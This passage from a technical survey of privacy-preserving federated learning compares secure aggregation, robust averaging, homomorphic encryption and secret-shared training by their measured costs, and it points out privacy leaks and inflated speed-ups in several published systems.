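| OPA | 1,000 | – | – | – | 0.31 s | – |
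| OPA | 20,000 | 50,000 | – | – | – | 2.36 MB per client |
| Willow | per client | 100,000 | 1.8 s for the proof, 0.009 s to encrypt | 0.12 s to decrypt, 0.41 s per client checked | 0.41 s per client | 494 kB per client, 124 kB per decryptor |
| WillowFold | 8 million | – | – | under 1 s to check the proof | – | 60 kB proof |
| OPA, in DisAgg's test | 100,000 | 100,000 | 27.8 s | 0.2 s | 211.2 s | 6.9 s per client, 1.2 s per member |
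| DisAgg | 100,000 | 100,000 | 6.2 s | 18.8 s | 8.9 s | 13.6 s per client, 3.7 s per member |

None of these rows has an unprotected run beside it, so they give absolute costs and not overhead ratios.

Including set-up, a round took 298.3 seconds with OPA and 65.3 seconds with DisAgg, so DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast. Mehmood and colleagues timed the computation on one machine with an Intel Xeon Gold 5220 processor and 128 GB of memory, running 30 processes in parallel. They calculated the transfer times, assuming phones upload at 2 MB/s and download at 20 MB/s, and the server sends at 25 GB/s. They ran OPA in their own simulator, so their implementation may account for part of the gap. The gap is smaller for smaller models. DisAgg was 3.2 times as fast at 10,000 parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1,000.

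Much of OPA's computation and memory use comes from its matrix, which has 2,048 numbers for every model parameter. For a model with 100,000 parameters, a client does about 205 million multiplications to make one mask. At 1.1 million parameters, the matrix would take up about 36 GB at 128 bits per number. Mehmood and colleagues left OPA out of their training test at that size because it needed too much memory.

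### Which costs grow, and which only move

In all of these protocols, every ordinary client still uploads something as long as its update, so upload size grows with d. Willow's 494 kB upload is about 2.5 times the size of 100,000 plain 16-bit numbers, and OPA's 2.36 MB upload is about 12 times the size of 50,000 plain 32-bit numbers. As with pairwise masks, each upload also grows slightly with the number of clients. In Willow, the encrypted part of a 100,000-parameter update grows from 379 kB with 1,000 clients to 540 kB with 10 million.

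Willow's server spends most of its time checking clients' proofs. It needs 0.04 milliseconds to add a client's update of 100,000 parameters and about 9,000 times as long to check that client's proof. For 1,000 clients, this comes to nearly seven minutes of processor time, against 2.5 seconds for Flamingo. However, the check takes no longer for a larger model, and the server can spread the checks over many processors as messages arrive. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that the server's computation for a million clients with 10 million parameters each would cost less than 50 US cents at 2024 cloud prices. This modest bill seems worth paying to avoid a long wait when phones keep connecting and disconnecting.

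OPA's committee does little work, but the total grows with the number of clients, n. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou say that a larger committee can reduce each member's work to the logarithm of n, but their numbers support a smaller reduction. If each of 1,000 clients sends shares to 50 members, the committee handles 50,000 shares. Their enlarged committee would have about 500 members, so each would handle about 100 shares, while the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about ten.

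DisAgg mostly moves work from the server to the aggregators, which are phones. Its server computes far less than OPA's, but the aggregators' work grows with both n and d. With a million clients and a million parameters, each aggregator would have to download 12 GB per round, which would take ten minutes on the assumed connection. An OPA committee member would download 32 MB. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that a larger committee could reduce the 12 GB to 269 MB while keeping DisAgg three times as fast as OPA. By their formula, that committee would need more than 59,000 phones.

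Even a single message takes longer to send over a slow connection. In a test with 100 clients, 10 of them on 3G, DisAgg was slower than OPA when the server waited for every client. DisAgg was faster than OPA when the server dropped the 3G clients, but dropping them reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images by about 1.5% after 30 rounds.

### Limiting updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, including malicious ones. Suppose 100 clients normally send updates of length at most 1, but one of them is an attacker and sends an update of length 1,000. This can shift the average by 10, far more than all the honest clients could together. A limit of 1 on the length, known as a norm bound, would limit the attacker's effect on the average to 0.01.

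In ordinary training, the server measures the length of each update and scales down or rejects any that exceed a limit. When the updates are hidden, clients can prove in zero knowledge that they respect the limit, or several servers can check it jointly without any of them seeing an update. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches at 818,000 parameters. RoFL, which uses one server and proofs, took 4,742 seconds, while ELSA, which uses two servers, took 18. The time needed for checking therefore depends largely on whether a second, independent server is available.

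Some systems save work by limiting each parameter of an update separately instead of limiting the update's overall length. This is a much looser restriction. With 100,000 parameters and a limit of 1 on each, an update can have a length of as much as about 316, the square root of 100,000.

No norm bound can stop attackers who send harmful updates of normal length. Robust averaging rules try to catch these by comparing updates with one another:

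- **Trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. For the values 2, 3, 4 and 50, the plain average is 14.75. Dropping one value at each end gives 3.5.
- **Krum** measures the distance between every pair of updates, scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours, and keeps only the one with the best score.
- **FLTrust** gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one the server computed itself, from a small dataset that it trusts.

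### Robust averaging in PRoVeFL

PRoVeFL runs all three rules on encrypted updates and needs at least two servers, one of them honest. Each client splits its update into one piece per server and encrypts the pieces. It then multiplies the encrypted values by a secret random number that no single server has, and sends one piece to each server. Decrypting anything requires all the servers.

The servers compute distances or differences on the encrypted values and then decrypt the results. Every value is multiplied by the same positive number, which preserves the order, so the servers can sort and select using the decrypted results. This avoids comparing encrypted numbers, which is very slow.

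Kasyap and colleagues tested the system on a machine with Xeon E5-4650 v4 processors, 112 logical CPUs and 256 GB of memory. With two servers, a limit on each parameter and a model of 100,000 parameters, a client needed 0.18 seconds and sent about 10 MB, whether there were 50 clients or 200. Each server needed 0.76 seconds for 50 clients and 2.9 seconds for 200. With 500,000 parameters, the client's time rose to 0.73 seconds and its upload to 20 MB. An unprotected update would take 0.4 MB for the smaller model and 2 MB for the larger one.

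Robust rules cost far more than bounds. These are the communication costs with two servers and 100,000 parameters, in GB:

| Rule | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| FLTrust | 0.026 | 0.132 | 0.263 | 0.527 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.061 | 0.824 | 2.257 | 5.924 |
| Krum | 0.110 | 3.220 | 13.030 | 26.180 |

FLTrust compares each update only with the server's own, so its overhead grows linearly with n. Krum compares every pair of updates, and 100 clients form 4,950 pairs, at about 2.6 MB per pair. At the same rate, the 19,900 pairs formed by 200 clients would take 52 GB. The reported figure is 26 GB, exactly half of that, so it may be too low. Krum's computing time also grows with the number of pairs, and Kasyap and colleagues call its delays "prohibitive" for large deployments.

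In return, training can tolerate many malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, with a model of 273,000 parameters, all three rules reached about 90% accuracy without an attack and lost little accuracy when 40% of the clients were malicious. Encryption did not notably change these results. One of the two attacks tested was a backdoor, which teaches a model to misbehave only on inputs that carry a certain trigger. A backdoor can succeed without lowering accuracy on ordinary images, so these results are better evidence of robustness to attacks meant to lower accuracy than of robustness to backdoors.

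Clients give up some privacy for this protection. Krum outputs one client's complete update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. With trimmed mean, the servers see the difference between any two updates for each parameter, multiplied by a secret number. If two dishonest clients shared their updates with a server, they could divide the difference it sees by the true difference to find the secret number, then work out everyone else's update. Kasyap and colleagues add random offsets to the values to prevent this, but the offsets must be smaller than the gaps between values to preserve their order. A close estimate of the secret number therefore still looks possible.

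The check on the servers creates another weakness. Each client publishes a disguised version, called a commitment, of every value in its update so that the servers can verify one another's arithmetic. Clients add no randomness of their own to the commitments, so if they round their values to 16 bits, anyone can compute the commitments for all 65,536 possible values and match them against the published ones to find each client's values.

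## Homomorphic encryption of model updates

With homomorphic encryption (HE), clients encrypt their updates, the server adds up the encrypted updates, and the clients decrypt the total. HE can therefore hide even the sum from the server, which secure aggregation does not. In the simplest version, each client sends one message per round and the server adds whatever arrives, so no extra work is needed if a client drops out. The main drawback is the size of the encrypted data. In published tests, payloads grew by factors of about 2 to almost 29,000, depending largely on how many numbers the software put in each ciphertext.

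### Paillier encryption

Early systems used the Paillier scheme of 1999. Its public key is a large number P, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number m, the client picks a random r and computes

(1 + P)^m × r^P mod P²

In the Paillier encryption scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts adds their exponents, so the product decrypts to the sum of the two encrypted numbers. At a typical modern security level, the public modulus has about 3,072 bits and a ciphertext has twice as many, or 768 bytes. Encrypting each four-byte parameter separately therefore makes an update 192 times larger. For a model with 100 million parameters, each client would send 76.8 GB per update.

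Most of that space is wasted, because one ciphertext can hold a number as long as P. According to *DictPFL* (Xue, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), BatchCrypt (2020) and similar systems round the values to fewer bits and pack many of them into each ciphertext. With 16-bit values and 5 spare bits for summing values from 32 clients, 146 values fit in 3,072 bits, and the 76.8 GB shrinks to about 0.53 GB. Every value is still encrypted, though the rounding loses some precision. Each encryption still requires raising a number thousands of bits long to a huge power.

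### How BFV and CKKS add encrypted numbers

Newer systems mostly use BFV or CKKS, two lattice-based schemes. Both hide a value by adding a multiple of a secret key and a small random error. In a toy version, the secret key s is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. Clients multiply each value m by a scale, Δ = 100, to leave room for the error e. They pick a random a and send the pair (b, a), where b = Δm − a·s + e.

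| | Value m | a | Error e | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 2 | 123 | +3 | 342 |
| Client B | 3 | 456 | −2 | 106 |
| Server's sum | 5 | 579 | +1 | 448 |

To decrypt the sum, a client computes 448 + 579 × 7 = 4,501, reduces it modulo 1,000 to 501, and divides by 100 to get 5.01. BFV works with whole numbers and rounds this to exactly 5, while CKKS works with decimals and keeps the 0.01 error.

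In the real schemes, a, b, s and e are polynomials with N coefficients (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024, *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*). N, the ring dimension, is a power of two, usually in the thousands, so one ciphertext can carry thousands of numbers, and the server adds them all at once.

A larger scale makes the CKKS error smaller. With 32 clients, each adding an error of at most 19.2 before division by a scale of 2⁴⁰, the total is off by less than 0.000000001. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested different scales with three clients and an image model of 1.7 million parameters. Accuracy fell by up to 1.85 percentage points with a 14-bit scale but did not change with scales of 33 bits or more. The larger scales did not increase the size of the ciphertexts.

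### Working out the size of a ciphertext

A ciphertext consists of two polynomials with N coefficients each, and every coefficient is a number below the modulus q. Its size is therefore

**2 × N × log₂q bits**

If the ciphertext carries N numbers, each one takes up 2 log₂q bits. CKKS normally carries only N/2 numbers, because its usual encoding also has to support multiplication, so each takes up 4 log₂q bits. The ring dimension N cancels out, but it still matters indirectly because a larger modulus q needs a larger N to stay secure.

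The default settings in Jin and colleagues' system put 4,096 numbers in each CKKS ciphertext, which implies N = 8,192. Their file sizes are consistent with two 64-bit words per coefficient. The formula then gives 2 × 8,192 × 128 bits, or 256 KiB, per ciphertext, and their actual files are 266 KiB. A model with 100 million parameters needs 24,415 ciphertexts. At 266 KiB each, they total 6.65 GB, which is 16.6 times the model's unencrypted size of 0.4 GB. Jin and colleagues measured the same expansion for BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters.

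Encryption enlarges very small models by a larger factor, because even a few numbers take up a whole ciphertext. A linear model with 101 parameters also produced a 266 KiB file, 241 times its original size.

### Who holds the decryption key

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share the same secret key, which a trusted authority usually creates. The server must then never collude with a client, because it holds everyone's encrypted updates and could decrypt them all if one client leaked the key.

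Threshold encryption removes this weakness by splitting the private key. Each client picks its own secret, and the private key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody ever computes. To create the public key, each client multiplies a shared random polynomial by its secret, negates the product, adds a small error and publishes the result. The sum of these results serves as the public key. To decrypt a total (b, a), each client multiplies a by its secret, adds some noise and sends in the result. Adding all the results to b cancels the key. In the version that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues analyse, every client must take part, so one missing client can block decryption.

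The noise added in the last step prevents an attack on the key. Someone who knows the true total and sees the decrypted one can work out the error inside the ciphertext, then use such errors to solve for the key. CKKS is exposed to this attack because its decrypted results include the error, while BFV is vulnerable only when decryption sometimes fails. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow a recommendation to add noise 2⁶⁴ times as large as the ciphertext's own error, which requires a larger modulus. With 32 clients and N = 8,192, the error alone could take up about 28 bits, and the added noise raises this to 97. Room for 20-bit values brings the modulus to about 118 bits, which the software rounds up to 120.

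*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, avoids the large noise. Each client encrypts with its own key, but all use the same random polynomial a, so they need to send only b. The sum of their ciphertexts is then encrypted under the sum of their keys. Each client also stores the error it added. During decryption it subtracts that error and adds a fresh one of ordinary size, so the modulus can be much smaller.

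The times below are for 32 clients and 16.4 million parameters, on one thread of a machine with 2.8 GHz Xeon Gold 6342 processors. They exclude set-up and network transfer. The sizes are for 100 million parameters and come from the formula.

| | Threshold BFV | Separate keys, BFV |
|---|---|---|
| Ring dimension | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Modulus | 120 bits | 42 bits |
| Encrypted update | 3.0 GB | 0.53 GB |
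| Expansion over 32-bit values | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Encryption, per client | 6.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Addition on the server | 2.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Joint decryption, per client | 28.8 s | 2.1 s |

Joint decryption also requires every client to upload a second time, sending 1.5 GB with threshold BFV or 0.53 GB with separate keys. With separate keys, each number takes up 42 bits in the first upload, while pairwise masking would need only 21 bits for the same 16-bit values and 32 clients.

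The scheme with separate keys can compute only sums and averages. Its keys include random parts that cancel only when every client contributes, so if a client drops out, the round fails and the clients must repeat the set-up. The set-up takes each client less than a second, even with 512 clients.

The choice between BFV and CKKS matters less than how the clients manage their keys. The group's earlier threshold tests used 32 clients, 1.6 million parameters and very high precision. On one thread of a laptop processor, BFV took 8.7 seconds and CKKS took 8.0 seconds.

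### Encrypting only the sensitive parameters

Jin and colleagues' system can encrypt only the parameters that reveal the most about the training data. Before training, each client scores every parameter by how much its gradient changes when the correct answers change. The server combines the scores without decrypting them, and the clients agree on which parameters to encrypt. They send the rest unencrypted.

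With three clients and a vision transformer of 86.4 million parameters, full encryption produced 5.35 GiB of data and took 112.5 seconds. Encrypting a tenth of the parameters reduced this to 0.82 GiB and 30.9 seconds. Without encryption, the figures were 0.32 GiB and 17.7 seconds.

If only 10% of each update is encrypted, the server can read the other 90%. In Jin and colleagues' tests on a small image model, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of parameters was enough to stop one reconstruction attack, while random selection required encrypting at least 42.5%. Stopping an attack on BERT required encrypting the most sensitive 30%. They recommend encrypting the most sensitive 30% plus the first and last layers.

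Xue and colleagues object that the clients compute the scores only once, although a parameter's sensitivity changes during training. Using a newer attack, they recovered images with up to 23% similarity to the originals when 30% of the gradients were unencrypted. The unencrypted part therefore still leaks information, although a person may not recognise the recovered images. Partial encryption that stops one attack may also fail against a later one, so it is much weaker protection than full encryption.

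### Training fewer parameters

Clients can also shrink the update and encrypt all of it. To do this, they train an adapter, a small set of new parameters, while the original model stays frozen. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a 768 × 768 matrix, two matrices of rank 8 contain 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

Jin and colleagues report that LoRA reduced BERT's payload from 6.78 GiB for the fully encrypted model to 16.7 MiB, which is smaller than even the unencrypted model's 418 MiB. The server can read none of the adapter's values. However, LoRA restricts how the model can change, which may limit what it learns.

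DictPFL shrinks updates further by freezing one of the two thin matrices. It computes this "dictionary" from a pretrained model's weights and gives every client the same copy. Clients train only the other matrix, which at rank 4 has 3,072 numbers in the example above. They also stop sending parameters whose gradients have stayed among the smallest for several rounds. All clients must drop the same parameters, because the server adds ciphertexts position by position and cannot realign them. Clients therefore choose which parameters to drop using past averages, which they all have, and occasionally bring dropped parameters back.

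With three clients, DictPFL sent 402 to 748 times less data than full encryption and trained 28 to 65 times as fast. Xue and colleagues report that it takes less than twice as long as unencrypted training. Its accuracy depends on the rank. In grading eye disease from retinal photographs, it reached 82.0% at rank 4 and 74.3% at rank 2, compared with 82.7% for full training.

DictPFL's speed-ups are partly due to an inefficient baseline. Xue and colleagues used N = 65,536 and a 1,555-bit modulus, which allow longer encrypted calculations than adding updates requires. If clients sent ciphertexts at that full modulus, each number would take 778 bytes and 100 million parameters would take 78 GB, about 12 times as much as with Jin and colleagues' settings. Compared with a leaner system that encrypts the full update, DictPFL would still send far fewer numbers, but its speed advantage would probably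 be smaller.

### Hybrid encryption

Hybrid encryption moves most of the work from clients to the server. In Correia, Silva and colleagues' system (*Federated Learning*, 2025), a client encrypts its update with PASTA, a conventional cipher that barely enlarges the data. The client also sends its PASTA key, encrypted with BFV. The server runs PASTA's decryption using the still-encrypted key, which turns the update into BFV ciphertexts that the server can add.

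Correia and colleagues trained an 8,000-parameter model on handwritten digits with 12 clients, four of which trained in each round. They used Google Colab with a 2.2 GHz Xeon processor and a T4 graphics card. Uploads were more than 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone, but total traffic only halved because the server still sent back BFV ciphertexts. A client took 12.5 seconds per round, including 11.8 seconds for training and evaluation, compared with 17.9 seconds per round with BFV alone.

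The server needed 1,451 seconds to convert each client's update, which added up to 1.6 hours per round. By comparison, adding ordinary BFV updates took 0.09 seconds. Conversion time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so at this speed a 100-million-parameter update would take 210 days to convert. The server could finish sooner by splitting the work across many processors, but the total computation would stay about the same.

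Even the saving in uploads looks inflated, because the BFV software evidently packed its ciphertexts poorly. The 8,000 encrypted values take up at least 17 kB, which implies BFV uploads of at least 34 MB. With the same ring dimension of 16,384, all 8,000 values would fit into one BFV ciphertext of less than 2 MB.

The hybrid system hides updates from the server, but its clients all share one BFV key. A client that colluded with the server could decrypt another client's PASTA key and use it to decrypt that client's update. The hybrid system's accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for BFV and 98.9% without encryption. PASTA's arithmetic limits sums to 65,537. With 8-bit values, four clients and 63 batches of data per client, sums could reach 64,512, so adding one more client of the same size would require coarser rounding.

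### Measured overheads

Published overheads differ partly because researchers time different things. This table divides the payload and time with encryption by the same measure without it:

| Test | Parameters | Clients | Payload ratio | Time ratio | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedHENet | One output layer | 10 | 2.25 | 1.05 | All training, in one round |
| Böhm and colleagues | About 2,000 | 20 | About 29,000 | 1.04–1.17 | All training, over 20 rounds |
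| Jin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 3 | 16.6 | 8.7 | Aggregation only |
| Jin and colleagues, BERT | 109 million | 3 | 16.6 | 7.0 | Aggregation only |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 2 | 6.74 billion | 3 | 30.9 | 5.4 | Aggregation only |

*FedHENet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) has low overhead because it encrypts very little data, and only once. Clients run their images through a frozen model and compute the statistics needed to solve for a final layer directly. On a workstation with an i7-10700KF processor and an RTX 3080 graphics card, encryption added 0.84 seconds per client to a total of 2.9 minutes.

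Each client encrypts only one matrix of statistics and sends two others unencrypted. Dopico-Castro and colleagues consider only the encrypted matrix sensitive. However, the server can multiply the other two together to get a weighted summary of how the client's image features vary together, so it still learns something about the data. Because the payload ratio of 2.25 reflects only partial encryption, it does not indicate the overhead of encrypting a whole update.

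In *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning*, Böhm, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to classify brain scans. Some models included quantum layers, which the researchers simulated on ordinary processors. Each run had 48 logical cores of an AMD EPYC 7551P and 200 GB of memory. Clients took 1.3 to 1.7 seconds to encrypt an update, but the server took about a minute to combine 20 encrypted updates, compared with a few hundredths of a second without encryption.

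Encryption added 26 to 37 minutes to each full run. This was 17% of the shortest run, which took 205 minutes unencrypted, but only 4% of the longest, because quantum simulation lengthened that run's training to 682 minutes.

These times also exclude network transfer. The model sent to each client grew from 9 KiB to 259 MiB, and the server received about 13 GiB per round. On a 1 Gbit/s server connection, uploads and downloads would add about two and a half minutes to a round that took about ten minutes without encryption.

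Böhm and colleagues acknowledge that they left the library's settings untuned and encrypted each layer separately, but their figures suggest that poor packing added even more overhead. The data sent to a client comes to 128 KiB per parameter, both for the models with about 2,000 parameters and for one with 4,145, as expected if every number had its own ciphertext. With Jin and colleagues' settings, all 2,000 parameters would fit into one 266 KiB file. Poor packing would also explain why a model with 12.9 million parameters ran out of memory, since at 128 KiB per parameter it would need about 1.5 TiB.

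Jin and colleagues' higher time ratios exclude local training, which would lower the ratios if it were included. They ran these tests on an i7-7700 processor with 32 GB of memory. Aggregation took 137 seconds with encryption and 20 seconds without it for BERT, and 3.6 hours with encryption and 40 minutes without it for Llama 2. Llama 2's payload ratio is nearly twice BERT's because its unencrypted version uses two bytes per parameter, while BERT's uses four. Both models need about the same number of encrypted bytes per parameter.

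For models as large as BERT and Llama 2, network speed largely determines how much time encryption adds. Jin and colleagues measured 15.6 MB/s between data centres in the western United States and northern Europe, and 592 MB/s between centres within one region. If clients train BERT for an hour per round, then upload their updates at the same time and download the result, encryption would lengthen the round by 27% over the slower connection and 4% over the faster one. A fully encrypted Llama 2 update is 417 GiB, so each client would need eight hours just to upload it over the slower connection, compared with 14 minutes for the unencrypted model.

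## Training on secret-shared or fully encrypted data

In the systems described so far, clients compute their updates on unencrypted data and see the shared model in every round. Other systems compute the gradients on secret-shared or encrypted data, so no party sees the model while it trains. This prevents Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, in which a client recovered other clients' sentences by comparing the model before and after a round. This protection requires far more computation, because combining updates takes only addition, while training also takes huge numbers of multiplications and comparisons.

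### Multiplying secret-shared numbers

Suppose two servers each hold a share of a hidden number. Each share looks random, but the two add up to the number modulo a fixed value, such as 100. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its own shares. To multiply a hidden number by a public one, each server multiplies its own share by the public number. The servers can therefore apply a layer with public weights without exchanging messages, as *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains.

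Multiplying two hidden numbers, x and y, is harder because the product includes terms that neither server can compute alone, such as server 1's share of x times server 2's share of y. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. A dealer prepares the triple in advance and splits each number into shares, one for each server.

| | x = 6 | y = 7 | a = 4 | b = 2 | c = 8 |
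|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 81 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 35 |
| Server 2 | 25 | 67 | 54 | 12 | 73 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. Server 1 gets 31 and 50, server 2 gets 71 and 55, and they send each other these results. Both servers then add the results modulo 100 to get E = x − a = 2 and F = y − b = 5. These values reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and the servers never reuse a triple.

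Since xy = (a + E)(b + F) = c + Eb + Fa + EF, each server can now compute a share of the product:

- Server 1: 35 + 2 × 90 + 5 × 50 + 2 × 5 = 475, or 75
- Server 2: 73 + 2 × 12 + 5 × 54 = 367, or 67

The shares add up to 142, which is 42 modulo 100, the product of 6 and 7. This multiplication took one exchange of messages, and with a triple of matrices, one exchange is enough for a whole matrix multiplication. The dealer must not collude with either server.

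### Why activation functions need extra messages

ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. To compute it, the servers multiply each number by a secret-shared bit that is 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not.

Neither server can tell from its own share whether the hidden number is negative. Suppose the shares add up to the hidden number modulo 100, with 50 to 99 standing for −50 to −1. If server 1 holds 81, the hidden number is 6 when server 2 holds 25, but −14 (represented as 86) when server 2 holds 5. The servers therefore usually convert their shares into shares of individual bits and add those, passing carries along, which takes several exchanges.

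According to *ARIANN* (2020), a ReLU takes ten exchanges in FALCON, an earlier system with three servers, but two in AriaNN. AriaNN uses function secret sharing, in which a dealer splits the comparison into two keys. The servers reveal the number being compared with a random mask added, and each applies its key to get a share of the answer.

Comparisons also require a lot of communication. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, on secret shares. Comparing one 64-bit number took 432 bytes of traffic per server, 54 times the size of the number. They reduced this to 192 or 88 bytes by comparing less precise copies of the numbers. Even so, the non-linear functions GELU and softmax accounted for 71% of the traffic in a training step on short film-review sentences, and the linear layers for 3%.

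### How much time network delay costs

Xie and colleagues count 1,208 exchanges per training step, not including the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes. Over 150 steps, with a 40 ms round trip, the delay adds up to

**1,208 exchanges × 0.04 s × 150 steps = 7,248 s, or about 2 hours**

If both servers send at the same time, an exchange takes half a round trip, and the total falls to one hour. On a local network with a 0.8 ms round trip, the same formula gives 2.4 minutes.

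The measured run on the slower network took 27.7 hours, so network delay accounts for at most about 7% of that time. Bandwidth matters much more. Each server handles 25.9 GB of traffic per step, and if half of this goes in each direction, the transfer takes 518 of the step's 664 seconds at 200 Mbit/s.

Network delay accounts for a larger share of the running time in deep networks with small batches, because each extra layer adds exchanges between the parties, while a larger batch only adds to the data sent. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, takes 335 exchanges in FALCON and 9 in AriaNN. With 20 such layers and a delay of 70 ms per exchange, batch normalisation adds nearly eight minutes of waiting to each forward pass in FALCON and 13 seconds in AriaNN.

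### Rounding and approximation

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so the servers store each value as a multiple of a small step. Xie and colleagues use 64-bit integers and a step of 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015. Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of fractional bits, so each server cuts the extra bits off its own share. The servers can do this without communicating, but occasionally the shortened shares combine to give a result that is off by about four billion. The chance of this is roughly one in two billion if the product is 1, and one in two million if it is 1,000. A training step involves millions of these operations, so some steps contain such an error.

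Xie and colleagues' servers check whether any number in the gradient exceeds 10, which happens almost only after such an error. They keep the result as a secret-shared bit and multiply the update by it, which cancels a faulty step without revealing that it was faulty. This cancelled about 10% of steps on film-review sentences averaging 17 tokens, but half the steps on Yelp reviews averaging 100 tokens, wasting half the computation on Yelp. Leaving the faulty steps in lowered accuracy on one language-reasoning task from 65.7% to 52.7%, which is close to guessing.

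Very small numbers also cause problems. The Adam optimizer divides by the square root of an average of past squared gradients, and 91% of these averages were too small to store, so Xie and colleagues scaled them up. With these corrections, accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with unprotected training on the same four tasks.

Cruder approximations can reduce accuracy more. In AriaNN's test of an 18-layer image model, exact batch normalisation gave 93.6% accuracy. An approximation with three rounds of refinement gave 89.2% when it started from the previous batch's result, but 60.1% when it started from scratch.

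### Training under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption can avoid the constant exchanges, but a ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications before it needs refreshing, a slow operation called bootstrapping. The CKKS scheme also cannot directly compare numbers, so designers replace activation functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

In *POSEIDON* (2020), each party computes gradients on its own data with an encrypted model, using a version of CKKS that splits the key among all parties. The parties refresh ciphertexts together in one exchange. This is several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary bootstrapping. The model stays hidden even if all parties but one collude, provided they follow the protocol.

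Ten parties trained a digit-recognition network with about 55,000 parameters in 1.5 hours, using Xeon E5-2680 v3 servers on a simulated 1 Gbit/s network with a 0.17 ms delay. With a fixed amount of data per party, the training time hardly depended on the number of parties. Larger models took much longer. Training a small image model with 50 parties on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, was estimated to take 1,404 hours, or about 58 days.

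POSEIDON also trained unencrypted models on pooled data to separate the effect of polynomial activation functions from that of encryption. Switching to polynomials reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 91.3% on digits and from 54.6% to 52.1% on CIFAR-10. The choice of activation function mattered more. With three parties and a wider digit network, accuracy was 92.5% with a polynomial version of softplus (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 96.2% with a polynomial version of tanh.

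Polynomial activation functions work only while their inputs stay small. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) used z² + z, which gives 90 for an input of −10, where ReLU would give 0. In unencrypted tests on breast-cancer data, all ten training runs diverged with one common method of scaling the inputs, while another method gave 96.4% accuracy.

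Mihara's encrypted training needed no exchanges. An RTX 4090 graphics card trained a digit-recognition network of about 6,800 parameters on ten passes over 4,800 images in 49 minutes, while a CPU took 41 hours. Accuracy was 90.35%, against 90.41% without encryption. However, one person holds the key and can decrypt everything, so several parties could use this system only if they all trusted that person.

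### Growth with the number of clients

In AriaNN-FL, the federated version of AriaNN, the server trains jointly with every client. A server that can handle 16 clients at a time needs four turns for 64 clients, and it stores a separate model for each client. In *WW-FL* (2023), clients instead send secret shares of their data to clusters of servers, which do all the training. This suits phones, but each cluster's work grows as more clients join.

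In *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025), clients train the model in pairs. Each client holds one share of the model and of both clients' data, and two servers only combine the results. Every new pair brings its own processors, so computing time stays nearly constant as clients join.

With 16,000 clients holding 46 MB of data each, FuSeFL was up to 13.6 times as fast per pass as AriaNN-FL and up to 9.6 times as fast as WW-FL with 16 clusters. In an accuracy test with 16 clients, it was only 1.43 times as fast as AriaNN-FL. The model was a small three-layer network for recognizing digits. All three systems assume honest-but-curious participants.

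The large-scale figures are weak evidence about real deployments. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini ran everything on one machine with four processor cores, which cannot run 16,000 clients at once, so those times must come from simulation or calculation. FuSeFL also sends all traffic between paired clients through one trusted server so that they can't learn each other's identity and collude. This makes its communication time about twice AriaNN-FL's and 32 times WW-FL's, and it grows with the number of clients. On a slower network, FuSeFL could lose much of its advantage.

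### Fine-tuning transformers

The strongest recent results use GPUs and train only a small adapter. Xie and colleagues trained an adapter with about 131,000 parameters in the last eight of RoBERTa-large's 24 blocks. The original model is public, so the data owner runs the first 16 blocks unencrypted. Two servers with one A100 each then train the adapter, using multiplication triples that a dealer prepares in advance. Training on 32 film-review sentences took 2.5 hours on a fast network and generated 3.9 TB of traffic per server, not counting the dealer's work.

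*SecP-Tuning* (2025) tries many candidate prompts and keeps what works, instead of computing gradients. Training took 8.8 hours on the same task, though on different hardware. The method also reveals the model's output scores to the data owner during training. Xie and colleagues used these scores to build a copy of the adapter that gave the same answer as the original on 94% of test sentences. A model that the data owner trained alone already agreed on 88%, so the scores leaked some information, but they raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points.

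In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a two-layer BERT model under CKKS, replacing softmax with a simpler function of the distance between vectors. One batch of 16 texts took 651 seconds on an H200 graphics card, compared with 5,238 seconds for the best earlier method on the same card. Bootstrapping took about 60% of the time. Averaged over three tasks, encryption lowered the score from 0.750 to 0.746 with one replacement for softmax and from 0.755 to 0.736 with another.

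All the systems in this table assume honest-but-curious parties. The times are absolute, with no unprotected run for comparison.

| System | What it trained | Computing parties | Network | Time |
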